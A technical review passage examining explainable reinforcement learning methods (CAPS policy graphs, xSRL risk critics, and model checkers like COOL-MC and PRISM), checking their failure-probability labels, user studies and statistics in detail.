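### Reading the Mountain Car graph

A reader of the Mountain Car graph starts at the node "At the bottom and Moving right slowly" and follows the most probable actions. One later node, "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly", has a TS of 47 and an FP of 0%, which means the agent is about 47 steps from reaching the flag on the right-hand hill and its estimated risk of failure is zero. The agent always coasts at this node.

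In the standard version of this task, an episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps, so the only way to fail is to run out of time. Whether the car fails from a given node therefore depends partly on when it arrives there. If the node is 47 steps from the flag, a car that arrives at step 60 reaches the flag at about step 107, but one that arrives at step 170 runs out of time. The state contains only position and velocity, not the time step, so a node's FP is an average over early and late arrivals. An FP of 0% is plausible if the agent always reaches the node early.

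The 0% would have little support if it came from only three episodes, the number used for Mountain Car in the example command that McCalmon and colleagues published with their code. By the zero-failure bound, three episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 63%. The 100,000 samples for the network are much better evidence. If no episode lasts longer than 200 steps, they come from at least 500 episodes. If none of 500 episodes failed, the bound is 0.6%, provided that the samples come from the finished agent and every run passes through the node.

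TS is estimated from the smaller set of data. In the earlier example, where three visits were followed by 40, 47 and 54 steps, the standard error of the average is about 4 steps. The graph has no error margins, so a reader can't distinguish a TS based on three visits from one based on 300.

### Reading the Blackjack graph

In Blackjack, the player tries to get closer to 21 points than the dealer without going over. The player can "hit" (take another card) or "stick" (stop). According to the graph, the agent always hits with 16 points or fewer. It usually sticks but sometimes hits in two nodes where it has fewer than 19 points and the dealer has a strong card. It sticks in all the other nodes, two of which CAPS marks as critical.

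FP is above zero in every node, and Liu and colleagues write that the explanation using FP was "not precisely clear" for this game. They attribute this to chance and plan to extend the method to deal with it. But a positive FP is simply correct here, because even a perfect player often loses. The rules in the paper are enough to calculate some exact values for an agent that sticks:

| Player's total | Dealer's visible card | Player loses | Draw | Player wins |
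|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 11% | 34% | 55% |
| 18 | 10 | 57% | 11% | 32% |
| 18 | 6 | 31% | 11% | 59% |

The high failure probabilities make sense when compared across actions. Sticking on 18 against a 10 loses 57% of the time, but hitting without an ace that can count as 11 loses about 81% of the time, mostly because ten of the 13 card values take the total over 21. The agent is therefore right to stick. Explanations of this kind still work when outcomes depend on chance, and may be most useful there.

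What counts as failure is less clear. Wins and losses both lead to a single final node, "End of Game", and the paper doesn't specify whether a draw is a failure. When the player has 20 points and the dealer shows a 10, FP should be 11% if only losses count and 45% if draws count too.

TS is not very useful in this game. Liu and colleagues write that a player could go on indefinitely by sticking, but in the Farama Foundation's description of the game, the episode ends as soon as the player sticks or goes over 21. In that version, every node in which the agent always sticks has a TS of 1, whether the agent's chances are good or bad.

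### Open questions about the definitions

The paper doesn't give the value of H, which can greatly change FP. Suppose a Mountain Car agent always rocks back and forth at the bottom of the valley until time runs out after 200 steps, so its true failure probability is 100%. With H = 50, only the states in the last 50 steps, about a quarter of all visits, are within H steps of the failure. The network's input doesn't include the time, so it can't distinguish early visits to a position from late ones and would predict an FP of about 25% everywhere. With H = 200, it would predict 100%.

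It is also unclear how the samples were labelled. They are supposed to contain g(s), but g(s) is the unknown probability that the network is meant to learn. The researchers may have labelled each state by whether the run it came from went on to fail, or simulated many runs from each state and used the share that failed. Either method can work, but they have different errors.

It is also unclear which version of the agent produced the data. Liu and colleagues write that one can collect the samples by observing the agent "during execution", which suggests the finished agent. But Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues, whose methodology they follow, used runs from training with an artificially high share of failures. If Liu and colleagues did the same, FP would be too high for the finished agent. The published instructions for the code don't resolve this, because they cover only the 2022 version of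 CAPS and don't mention either number.

TS could mean the number of steps to success or to any ending. Liu and colleagues define it as the steps that the agent takes "to accomplish its task", which suggests that only successful runs count, but they also call it the episode length, which would include failed runs. The difference matters in risky nodes, where the numbers are most important, but not in nodes where the agent never fails, such as the one with 47 steps in Mountain Car.

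### When failure means taking too long

For tasks without an explicit goal, Liu and colleagues suggest setting a maximum episode length and counting any longer episode as a failure. TS and FP then describe the same quantity. If T is the number of steps remaining and L the number still allowed, TS is the average of T and FP is the probability that T exceeds L. By Markov's inequality, a basic result of probability theory,

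FP ≤ TS / L.

A node with a TS of 47 and 200 steps still allowed can't have an FP above 23.5%. TS often limits FP more tightly than this. If the episode has the same chance of ending at every step, TS determines FP exactly. With L = 200, a TS of 50 gives an FP of 1.8%, and a TS of 100 gives 13%, so FP adds no information. The same is true in the standard version of Mountain Car, even though that task has a goal.

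The rule is wrong for tasks where the agent should keep going as long as possible. It would count an agent that balances a pole until the end of the run as a failure, and one that drops it immediately as a success. Such tasks need the reverse rule, which CoachNet used for its walking robots. Driving tasks have a similar problem, because a crash after a few seconds ends the episode early.

Liu and colleagues let the user choose another definition, and they acknowledge that tasks without a clear goal may need different design choices. The 2022 tests of CAPS included pole balancing and a lunar landing. The 2023 tests replaced these with Gridworld and Taxi, and also used Mountain Car, Blackjack and Cliffworld.

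### What the fidelity test measured

Liu and colleagues measured the graphs' accuracy by fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that match the graph's. They ran each agent for about 2,000 timesteps and averaged the results over ten graphs per method. In four of the five tasks, CAPS had fidelity better than or comparable to that of the earlier graphs by Zahavy and colleagues and by Topin and Veloso. The exception was Cliffworld, where the agent's behaviour is so regular that Topin and Veloso's method can practically memorise it. Fidelity was similar for stochastic and deterministic policies.

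This test doesn't involve TS or FP, so changing the Mountain Car node's TS from 47 to 470 and its FP from 0% to 90% wouldn't affect the graph's fidelity.

The same 2,000 timesteps could have been used to roughly test TS, by comparing the number on each node with the steps the agent needed after each visit, but they would have been too few to test FP. In Mountain Car, 2,000 timesteps may contain as few as ten episodes, and ten episodes without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 26%.

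### Finding the state and predicting the action

The first user study had 163 responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw one of three still images from a Mountain Car episode, together with a CAPS graph, one of the two earlier kinds of graph, or no graph. Workers first had to say which node matched the image. They then learned the right answer and had to say what the agent would probably do next. A timer kept them on the first question for at least 60 seconds and on the second for at least 30, and correct answers earned a bonus.

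| Explanation | Responses | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Only one of the 33 workers without a graph predicted the action correctly. The car has three possible actions, so random guessing would have produced about 11 correct predictions. Intuition evidently misled people, which makes this a good task for showing that an explanation can help. All the differences in favour of CAPS were statistically significant.

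The comparison favours CAPS in one respect. Its nodes have labels such as "On the left slope", while the other two graphs have no labels in words, which is bound to make matching an image to a node harder. Among those who found the right node, 32 of 36 CAPS users predicted the action correctly, compared with 7 of 19 who used the graph by Zahavy and colleagues.

The paper's abstract gives different figures, 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method. These cover only the 20 slowest responses for each method, according to the 2022 paper by McCalmon and colleagues, which also breaks down the results by response time. Of the other 26 CAPS responses, 16 (62%) were right on both questions. People who take more time may well do better, but the figures for all responses, 70% and 16%, are the fairer summary.

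The 2022 paper already reports the same results for all responses, and CAPS did not yet have TS and FP at that point. The study is good evidence that the labelled graph helps people predict actions, but it did not test the effect of TS and FP.

### Reading the numbers

The second study did involve TS and FP. Liu and colleagues sent a link to 50 students from various disciplines at Wake Forest University. About three quarters knew nothing about reinforcement learning or had only heard of it. The students first read a description of a task and rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 3. They then saw the CAPS graph and answered three questions: how many steps the agent would need, how likely it was at the start to fail, and what it would do in a certain state. Next, they could ask up to three "what if" questions and judge whether the agent's behaviour in each scenario was optimal. They then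 rated their confidence again.

| | Gridworld | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 51 | 44 |
| Correct number of steps | 61% | 80% |
| Correct failure probability | 94% | 98% |
| Correct action | 96% | 98% |
| Confidence rose | 29% | 48% |
| Confidence unchanged | 51% | 34% |
| Confidence fell | 20% | 18% |

Almost everyone could find the failure probability. This was easy because the number is printed on the node, but it shows that people without training can read the graph.

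Students had more trouble with the number of steps. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of them counted the squares in the picture of Gridworld instead of looking at the graph. If so, a student could have counted the agent's route correctly and still been marked wrong because the answer differed from TS. The question tested whether answers matched the graph, and the paper doesn't show that the graph was right.

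### What the rise in confidence means

Liu and colleagues conclude from the larger rise in confidence in Mountain Car that their tool is more effective for difficult tasks. But students who began at 3, the top of the scale, could not become more confident, and there were many more of them in Gridworld (31 of 51) than in Mountain Car (16 of 44). Among the rest, confidence rose for 75% in both tasks (15 of 20 students in Gridworld and 21 of 28 in Mountain Car), so the apparent effect of difficulty disappears.

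According to the paper's abstract, 68.2% of users became more confident. That is 30 of the 44 students in Mountain Car, but confidence rose for only 21. The figure probably also includes students who started at 3, the top of the scale, and stayed there. The published averages suggest that there were about nine of them, which would bring the total to 30. In Gridworld, the same sum is 15 + 22 = 37 of 51, or 73%, which would fit the phrase "at least 68.2%" in the paper's introduction.

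The study had no control group, so it can't show what caused the changes. The students first rated their confidence before they saw the graph, so a later rise could be due to the graph's labels, the two numbers, the "what if" questions or more time with the task. The first rating also seems to have been about understanding the environment, and the last about understanding the agent. Some of the changes may also be chance, because students who start at either end of a short scale can only move toward the middle. In Gridworld, nine of the ten students whose confidence fell had started at the top of the scale.

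Confidence is a weak measure. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it measures only users' opinions, and that studies should measure what people can do with an explanation. Confidence does sometimes reflect ability. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) found that for one explanation method, users' accuracy in identifying an agent's goal rose with each level of confidence. In the study by Liu and colleagues, students whose confidence rose also answered the question about steps more accurately than the others, with 80% correct in Gridworld and 95% in Mountain Car. But the correct answer was whatever number the graph showed, so the study is evidence that people can read TS and FP, not that those values are right.

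### Testing whether people make better decisions

Huang and colleagues had used a more demanding test for critical states. They trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic in a simulator, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The second policy crashed only slightly more often, once in 640 timesteps compared with once in 700, but it failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies, either in ten critical states, in random states or in a one-minute recording. They then said whether they would take control from the car in each of a series of traffic situations.

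Participants who had seen the critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy, while the other two groups did not. Trust ratings showed a similar trend that was not statistically significant. This is much stronger evidence than a rise in confidence, because the study had comparison groups and measured whether people relied less on the worse policy.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers tested whether people notice errors in an explanation by showing 72 people sets of critical states from the game Pong, some with deliberate mistakes. Participants lost trust when the paddle moved the wrong way, but their trust ratings did not fall significantly when the set left out an important state or included an unimportant one. Even with a correct set, almost half would have taken control in a state that the policy could handle.

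Nobody has reported a similar experiment with wrong TS or FP values on a CAPS graph. These errors would probably be harder to notice than a paddle moving the wrong way, because an FP of 5% looks just as plausible when the true risk is 30%.

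## Risk critics in place of probabilities, 2024 to 2025

The 2023 version of CAPS labelled each node with a failure probability and a number of remaining steps. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included two of the CAPS researchers, instead labelled each node with the reward and the safety cost that the agent can still expect. The paper didn't cite the 2023 version of CAPS. It compared its graphs with those of the 2022 version, which had neither a failure probability nor a number of remaining steps, so its experiments can't show whether the new pair of values is better than the old one.

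### Two critics for a fixed policy

The method needs an environment that reports a safety cost separately from the reward, such as 1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A neural network called the risk critic estimates

Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + …],

where c₀ is the cost of taking action a in state s, c₁ is the cost one step later, and so on. After the first action, the agent follows its policy. The task critic, Q_task, has the same form, with rewards instead of costs and its own discount factor. An episode ends when the agent reaches its goal or violates a safety constraint.

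Separate critics can distinguish states that have the same value under a single value function. For example, the safe and risky states in the first section both had the value −3, but their risk values would be 0 and 0.2.

The risk critic learns from recorded transitions. For each one, its training target is

c + γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the policy would take there. Training minimises half the squared difference between the critic's estimate and this target. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the step had no cost, and the critic's estimate for the next state and action is 0.5. The target is then 0.45, so training raises an estimate of 0.3 and lowers one of 0.6.

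*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, a follow-up paper by the same group (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025), uses this target. The formula in *xSRL* leaves out both c and γ. This is probably a misprint, because a critic that gave every state the same value would satisfy the formula.

Since training needs only transitions and the policy's choice of actions, the critics work for any fixed policy, even if its internal structure is hidden. Shefin and colleagues add that many agents already have a task critic that can be used directly. However, such a critic's values may include more than the task reward, as with the Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) algorithm they used, which also rewards the agent for entropy.

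To label a node, the method averages the critic's values over the n states in the node and over the actions the policy takes in each:

Q_risk(B) = (1/n) Σ E[Q_risk(s, a)].

The paper writes this as Q_risk(B, a), but averaging over the actions removes a. The node therefore has one risk value, so a reader can't compare the agent's action with an alternative, as in the 2023 version of CAPS. The critics could provide such a comparison, because they take an action as input.

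The graph no longer shows the remaining horizon. A reader could recover it from Q_task only in special cases, such as a task with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, where Q_task is minus the number of steps left. If the same task is discounted, long and very long episodes have nearly the same value. With γ = 0.9, the value is −9.95 with 50 steps left and almost exactly −10 with 100 steps left.

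### Reading a discounted cost

Shefin and colleagues introduce Q_risk as an estimate of "future risk probability". The idea comes from research on training agents safely. *Recovery RL* (2020) defines such a critic as the "discounted future probability" of a violation and computes it by

Q_risk = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk at the next step],

where c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − c removes everything after a violation, which keeps the value between 0 and 1.

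Because of discounting, a value in this range depends on both how likely failure is and how soon it would happen, as Q-values do, so it still isn't the agent's failure probability. With γ = 0.9, certain failure 25 steps away has a value of 0.07, less than the 0.10 for a 10% chance of immediate failure.

If a violation costs 1 and ends the episode, the discounted value does give limits on the failure probability f. When at most H steps remain,

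Q_risk ≤ f ≤ Q_risk / γᴴ.

For a value of 0.1, γ = 0.99 and H = 100, f is between 10% and 27%. With γ = 0.9, the upper limit is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain f. A reader therefore needs to know the discount factor, which the main text of *xSRL* doesn't give. The limits also assume that the critic is accurate.

Le and colleagues show graphs for Navigation2, a task in which the agent has to reach a goal without entering a danger area. The start node has a risk estimate of −0.5, although the quantity being estimated is a sum of non-negative costs and can't be below zero. Each estimate also has a normalised value "to aid end-user interpretability". An estimate of −0.5 becomes 0.0, 0.75 becomes 83.3, 0.99 becomes 99.3 and 1.0 becomes 100.0. These pairs all fit a linear rescaling from the range −0.5 to 1 onto 0 to 100. A user could easily mistake 83.3 for a failure probability of 83%, but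 it only gives the estimate's position in the original range.

None of this matters much for the original use of risk critics, in which a safety mechanism, often called a shield, replaces the agent's action if the critic's value exceeds a threshold. The designer tunes the threshold for each environment, so doubling both the threshold and all the critic's values would not change which actions the shield replaces. Discounting can even be useful, since a shield should react first to danger that is close. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure so that an agent explores cautiously, but those overestimates would mislead the reader if they were used to label a node.

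Shields can also make the risk labels inaccurate. Both papers by the group define the risk critic for the original policy, which they call the task policy, but an agent whose shield takes over in dangerous states follows a different policy. In one graph of a shielded agent, a node close to the danger area has a risk estimate of 0.75, yet the shield's action leads from there to the goal. The estimate may be correct for the task policy alone, but it would then be far too high for the shielded agent. Neither paper describes retraining the critic after adding the shield.

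### What the fidelity test compared

Shefin and colleagues tested their graphs on Navigation2 with five versions of an agent. The first was a SAC agent in normal operation, and the second was the same agent in a stress test that made it take harmful actions. Two more combined SAC with a separate safety policy, one from AdvExRL, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, and the other from RRL-MF, a version of *Recovery RL*. The fifth came from SQRL, the method in *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which trains one policy for both the task and safety. The researchers ran each version for about 2,000 timesteps and averaged the results over five graphs.

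| Agent | Actions predicted correctly | Error of Q_risk | Error of Q_task | Choice of policy predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% | – |
| SAC in the stress test | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% | – |
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 32.6% | 59.2% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% | 94.7% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% | – |

For the three agents with safety training, the graph predicts only about a third of the actions correctly. It scores 94.7% for RRL-MF, but Shefin and colleagues explain that the task policy made most of this agent's decisions. A graph that always predicted the task policy would also have scored well. For AdvExRL, the graph's 59.2% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two policies.

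The paper's introduction reports "less than 33.5% error in risk estimation, even under adversarial attacks". In the table, only the error for AdvExRL is within this limit. The other four range from 43.1% to 62.8%.

These errors are normalised root mean squared errors, which divide the typical size of the difference by a measure of scale, often the range of the reference values. The main text doesn't specify the divisor. If it was the range, assigning the midpoint to every node would give an error of at most 50%, so SQRL's 62.8% would be worse than an uninformed guess.

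The test compares the graph's risk values with "the values produced by the agent's policy", which are also critic values. It measures how much information the graph loses by grouping states, but doesn't test whether the critic is accurate. If the critic gave every state a value of 0.1, the graph would reproduce that value exactly, even if the agent failed in half its runs.

The paper does not compare predicted risk with observed failures, though this would have been easy. Such a test would score each visit to a node as γᵏ if a violation follows k steps later and as 0 if the run ends safely. The average score over all visits should match the node's Q_risk. The researchers recorded 500 episodes of the SAC agent for their stress tests. If all of them passed through a node with a true value of 0.1, the standard error of the average would be at most 0.013, small enough to reveal a badly wrong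 label.

### Whether the values helped users

Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people, some from among students at their university and others through the recruitment website Prolific. They divided them into nine groups of 30, one for each combination of three explanations and three safety methods. The explanations were the critic values for a few high-risk moments, a CAPS graph without the values, and the full xSRL graph.

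Participants read about the task and watched three videos, which showed the agent succeeding in normal operation, failing in a stress test, and succeeding in a stress test with a safety method in place. They then answered three questions about each of two agents, one unprotected and one protected: what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. In a fourth question, they judged which agent was safer.

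| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Chose the safer agent (AdvExRL) | Chose the safer agent (RRL-MF) | Chose the safer agent (SQRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 40% | 93% | 77% |
| Graph without values | 60.4% | 73.7% | 83% | 90% | 80% |
| Graph with values | 60.4% | 77.4% | 70% | 90% | 83% |

For unprotected agents, adding the values to the graph made no difference. The percentages correspond to 163 correct answers out of 270 both with and without them. For protected agents, the values raised correct answers from 199 to 209. If the answers were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 3.7 percentage points, as large as the difference. Shefin and colleagues report no significance test, but conclude that the results confirm their hypothesis that the combined explanation works better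 than either part alone.

The graph itself seems to have helped more. For unprotected agents, people with a plain graph gave 33 more correct answers than people with only the values, a difference of 12 percentage points, or nearly three standard errors.

The small gain for protected agents may not be due to the values. For AdvExRL and RRL-MF, the two with a separate safety policy, the xSRL graph also labels each action as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices in the node. This label is almost the answer to the question of why the agent chose its action. The graphs of unprotected agents have no such labels, so they are a cleaner test of the values, and the scores for those agents were equal.

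The gain also came from a single agent, the one protected by RRL-MF. A second table in the paper breaks down the results for protected agents by safety method. It lists scores of 81.1% with the values and 80% without them for AdvExRL, 78.9% and 40.2% for RRL-MF, and 72.2% and 73.3% for SQRL. The 40.2%, which would mean that the values almost doubled the RRL-MF score, must be an error. It doesn't fit the published average of 73.7% without the values, and no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives 40.2%. To match the average, the score must be 61 correct answers, or 67.8%. After this correction, there was one more correct answer with the values for AdvExRL, ten more for RRL-MF and one fewer for SQRL.

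When asked which agent was safer, 76 of 90 people answered correctly with the plain graph and 73 of 90 with the graph with values. Shefin and colleagues suggest that both graphs did well because they showed whether the agent reached the goal. The videos may also have revealed which agent was safer, since they showed an unprotected agent failing and a protected one succeeding.

A plain graph can also describe danger in words. Le and colleagues' graphs of Navigation2, for example, have labels such as "Very close to risk area" and "Agent has gone into the risk area". If the comparison graph had similar labels, participants would have learned little from adding a risk value. The values might be more useful in a task where dangerous states are hard to recognise from a description, but the study covered only Navigation2.

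### Finding and repairing weak spots

In the introduction, Shefin and colleagues say users were comparably accurate with and without the values. In their view, the main advantage of xSRL is that developers can look for weak spots on the graph, test them and repair the agent.

To demonstrate this, they made the SAC agent take harmful actions in some of the states in nodes with high risk values. When it did so in half of the cases, its safety, measured as the share of the maximum episode length in which it acts safely, fell by about 72%. They then added safety policies, and the one from AdvExRL limited the damage best.

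These results show that the agent is vulnerable in the selected states, but not that the risk values are a good way to find such states. Harmful actions would probably reduce an agent's safety in many states, and the experiments included no comparison with equally many harmful actions in random states or in states chosen by another method.

*xSRL* also defines critical states differently from Huang and colleagues. In *xSRL*, a state is critical if the risk value of an action the policy chooses is above a threshold. This value measures how much danger the agent is in when it follows its policy, whereas Huang and colleagues measure how much depends on the next choice. Under the *xSRL* definition, a car that can no longer avoid a crash is in a critical state even though its next action makes no difference, but a robot that always crosses a narrow bridge safely is not, even if one wrong step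 would be fatal. A developer who wants to know where a small disturbance could do great harm therefore needs Huang and colleagues' measure as well.

The repair doesn't require the graph. The shield checks the critic's value for each action and switches to a safety policy if the value is too high, so its success is evidence for the critic and the safety policy rather than for the graph. The graph can still usefully show where the shield intervenes. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shields generated by formal methods are often hard to interpret, and that decision trees representing them become too large to be explainable in practice. But Shefin and colleagues did not test whether developers with an xSRL graph find or fix more problems than developers without one.

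Le and colleagues extended the idea by combining the graph with a model checker and an automated search for failures. With 100 episodes per task, the search found 94 violations in a maze and 86 in Navigation2. After they added a shield, it found 63 and 57, about a third fewer. However, the search counts a violation whenever the risk critic's value exceeds a threshold, whether or not the agent goes on to fail. The shield relies on the same critic, so if the critic's value is wrongly low in a dangerous region, the search will record no violations there and the shield won't intervene. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the critic's error stays below a fixed limit for every state and action, but the experiments don't measure this error.

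### Critics in 2026

The group's next paper, *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), studies teams of agents in which one agent's failure spreads to others. Each node in its graphs is an agent instead of a group of states, and shows for how many timesteps that agent's policy was unstable. The edges show how strongly one agent influenced another. The graphs no longer give values for each state, and they include neither expected reward nor risk of failure.

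The evaluation is more convincing because the researchers disturbed a particular agent, so they knew where each failure began. Their method identified the right agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases. *AEGIS-RL* presents the framework of Le and colleagues under a new name and keeps the shield and the single-agent graph.

Other researchers have continued to develop risk critics for control. *FAITH* (2026) describes its critic as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, partly because discounting can change the result. The critic estimates whether some sequence of actions from a state would remain safe, while a policy graph should show what will happen under the agent's actual policy. A state can have a safe sequence of actions available and still be very dangerous under that policy.

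The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) comes closer to a number that could label a node. It predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will keep going for a stated number of further steps, and it is trained on records of whether the robot did so in earlier runs. Subtracting such a probability from 1 gives the probability of failure within those steps, with no discount factor to undo. But Ju and colleagues train the critic to give smooth and consistent predictions over time, and they combine several critics in a way that favours the pessimistic ones. Both choices make sense for a shield, but they can move the predictions away from the observed failure rate, so the output would need a calibration check before anyone presented it to users as a probability.

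## Bounds from model checkers, 2022 to 2026

A risk critic learns from samples, so someone has to check its values against real runs. If a complete model of the environment exists, a model checker can instead calculate the failure probability and the remaining horizon from that model. PRISM and Storm are widely used model checkers. Many environments are too large or too poorly known for exact calculation, so researchers have also used these programs to compute bounds and to analyse policy graphs built from samples.

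### Building the policy's chain

A model checker needs a description of the environment, which lists the variables that make up a state and gives the probability of each possible change for every action. This description does not include the trained network. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool that combines the two. The tool starts at the initial state, looks up the network's action there, and adds every state this action can lead to, along with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is the Markov chain that the policy induces, which the tool passes to the model checker Storm.

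In a later paper also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a simulated maintenance problem with three bridges. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year, the agent decides for each bridge whether to do nothing, carry out minor or major maintenance, or replace it, within a budget that is refilled every four years. An episode ends when a bridge fails or after 20 years. The full model has 156,579 states, but the trained policy's chain contains only the 27,856 it can reach. Building and checking this chain took 51 seconds and gave a failure probability of 3.55%, compared with zero for the best possible policy.

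The tool needs even less of the chain to compute the probability that any bridge ever falls into poor condition, because it can stop at the first poor state on each path. It used 5,174 states and took 6.5 seconds to compute a probability of 36.2%.

Gross doesn't report the remaining horizon, but the failure probability limits it. Since 96.45% of runs last the full 20 years, the horizon at the start must be between 19.3 and 20 years.

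### Two queries and one iteration

In PRISM, the query P=? [ F "error" ] returns the probability of reaching a state labeled "error". To get the expected number of remaining steps, the user assigns a reward of 1 to every step and enters R=? [ F "end" ], which returns the expected total reward collected before the run reaches a state labeled "end". Both queries return the value for the initial state unless the user asks for other states.

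Model checkers often solve the equations for f and h by value iteration, which *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) describes as a common procedure for probabilities and expected costs. It sets all values to zero, then repeatedly replaces each one with the right-hand side of its equation. For the three-state example from the first section, this gives:

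| Updates | f(A) | f(B) | f(C) | h(A) | h(B) | h(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.498 | 1 | 1.998 |

After k updates, f is the probability of failing within k steps, and h is the average run length when any run still going after k steps is stopped there. Both therefore approach their true values from below.

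It is harder to know when to stop updating the values. Suppose a state leads back to itself with probability 0.999999 and otherwise leads to success or failure with equal probability. The true failure probability is 50%, but the first update raises f only from 0 to 0.0000005. A program that stops once the values change by less than one in a million would stop there and return almost zero. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents a variant of value iteration that safely approximates both reachability probabilities and expected rewards.

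### When the expected number of steps is infinite

If 1% of runs enter a loop and never end, they contribute at least 0.01k steps to the average after k updates, so h grows without limit. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* defines the expected reward as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1. When a result is puzzling, the manual recommends checking that probability first, with P=? [ F "end" ].

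This rule can give an unexpected answer when someone asks for the number of steps to the goal. In the three-state example, a run from A reaches the goal with probability 0.9, so the query returns infinity, even though the average run ends after 2.5 steps. To return 2.5, the query needs a label "end" that includes failure as well as success. Computing the expected number of steps in successful runs requires the adjusted transition probabilities of Kemeny and Snell.

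If some runs can go on forever, a user can ask for the expected reward collected within a fixed number of steps. With a reward of 1 for each step taken before an ending, the expected reward from A within three steps is 2.25, the same as h(A) after three updates.

### Exact results for an inexact model

An exact calculation makes it easy to test changes to a policy, because sampling error cannot hide a small effect. Gross altered the network's input so that the policy always acted as if it were in the last four years of the plan. The policy's failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.54%. This suggests that the policy neglects maintenance towards the end of the plan, because a bridge failure after year 20 does not reduce its reward.

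The same approach can answer "why not" questions. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, studied a simulated cleaning robot that had a 60.3% probability of running out of energy. They changed its action in the states directly before a failure and rebuilt the chain. Actions suggested by a language model lowered the probability to 40.6%, while the policy's own second choices raised it to 66.0%. CAPS would have to estimate such effects with a network that may have been trained on few of the resulting states.

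However, the results depend on how accurate the model is. Gross chose most of the bridges' deterioration rates artificially, so the 3.55% cannot be applied to real bridges. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model estimated from the records of about 17,000 patients. In this model, the trained policy has a 12.49% probability of death, the lowest possible for any policy, while the worst policy has 36.7%. But each patient state in the model is a cluster of similar conditions, and the records date from 2001 to 2012. The previous dose of fluids was also the policy's most important input in 93.4% of states, and Gross warns that a rule based so heavily on it may not work outside the model.

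The tool also requires discrete states and actions, and a policy that uses only the current state. Even when it works, it produces a chain with thousands of states, so a readable explanation still requires grouping them.

### Ranges in place of exact probabilities

If a state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed, no program can list all the states. Bacci and Parker therefore divide the state space into regions and calculate ranges that hold for every state in a region.

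The method first finds a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each action across a region of states. For example, a policy might brake with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on where in the region the car is. An optimisation program calculates limits on the network's outputs over the whole region, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of sample points. For each action, the method also finds a region that encloses every possible next state. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which transitions have ranges of probabilities.

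To calculate an upper bound on failure, each update uses the probabilities that make failure most likely, while staying within the allowed ranges and adding up to 1. Suppose a region leads to region X with probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and otherwise to region Y. If the failure probability is 50% from X and 10% from Y, the worst case is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%, and the best case is 18%.

Bacci and Parker prove that the worst case within k steps is never below the true failure probability of any state in the region. With no steps left, this is clear, because a region counts as a failure if any of its states is one. Now suppose that the claim holds for k − 1 steps. The true probability for k steps is an average over the next states, and the actual transition probabilities lie within the ranges. The most harmful choice must therefore give at least as high a result. (The published proof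 uses all the upper limits at once, which may add up to more than 1, but the theorem doesn't need that step.)

A range that looks narrow for one step can become very wide over an episode. If the risk per step is between 1% and 3%, the probability of failing within ten steps is between

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% and 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26.3%.

The probability of failure within 50 steps is between 39.5% and 78.2%. If the episode can end only in failure, the expected number of remaining steps is between 33 and 100.

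### Splitting regions, and what it costs

The method narrows the ranges by splitting regions. It samples 1,000 points in a region, looks for the straight cut that best separates points where an action is likely from points where it is unlikely, and divides the region there. It continues until no action's range is wider than a threshold φ. The samples only help choose the cut, so the optimisation program still has to confirm the final ranges.

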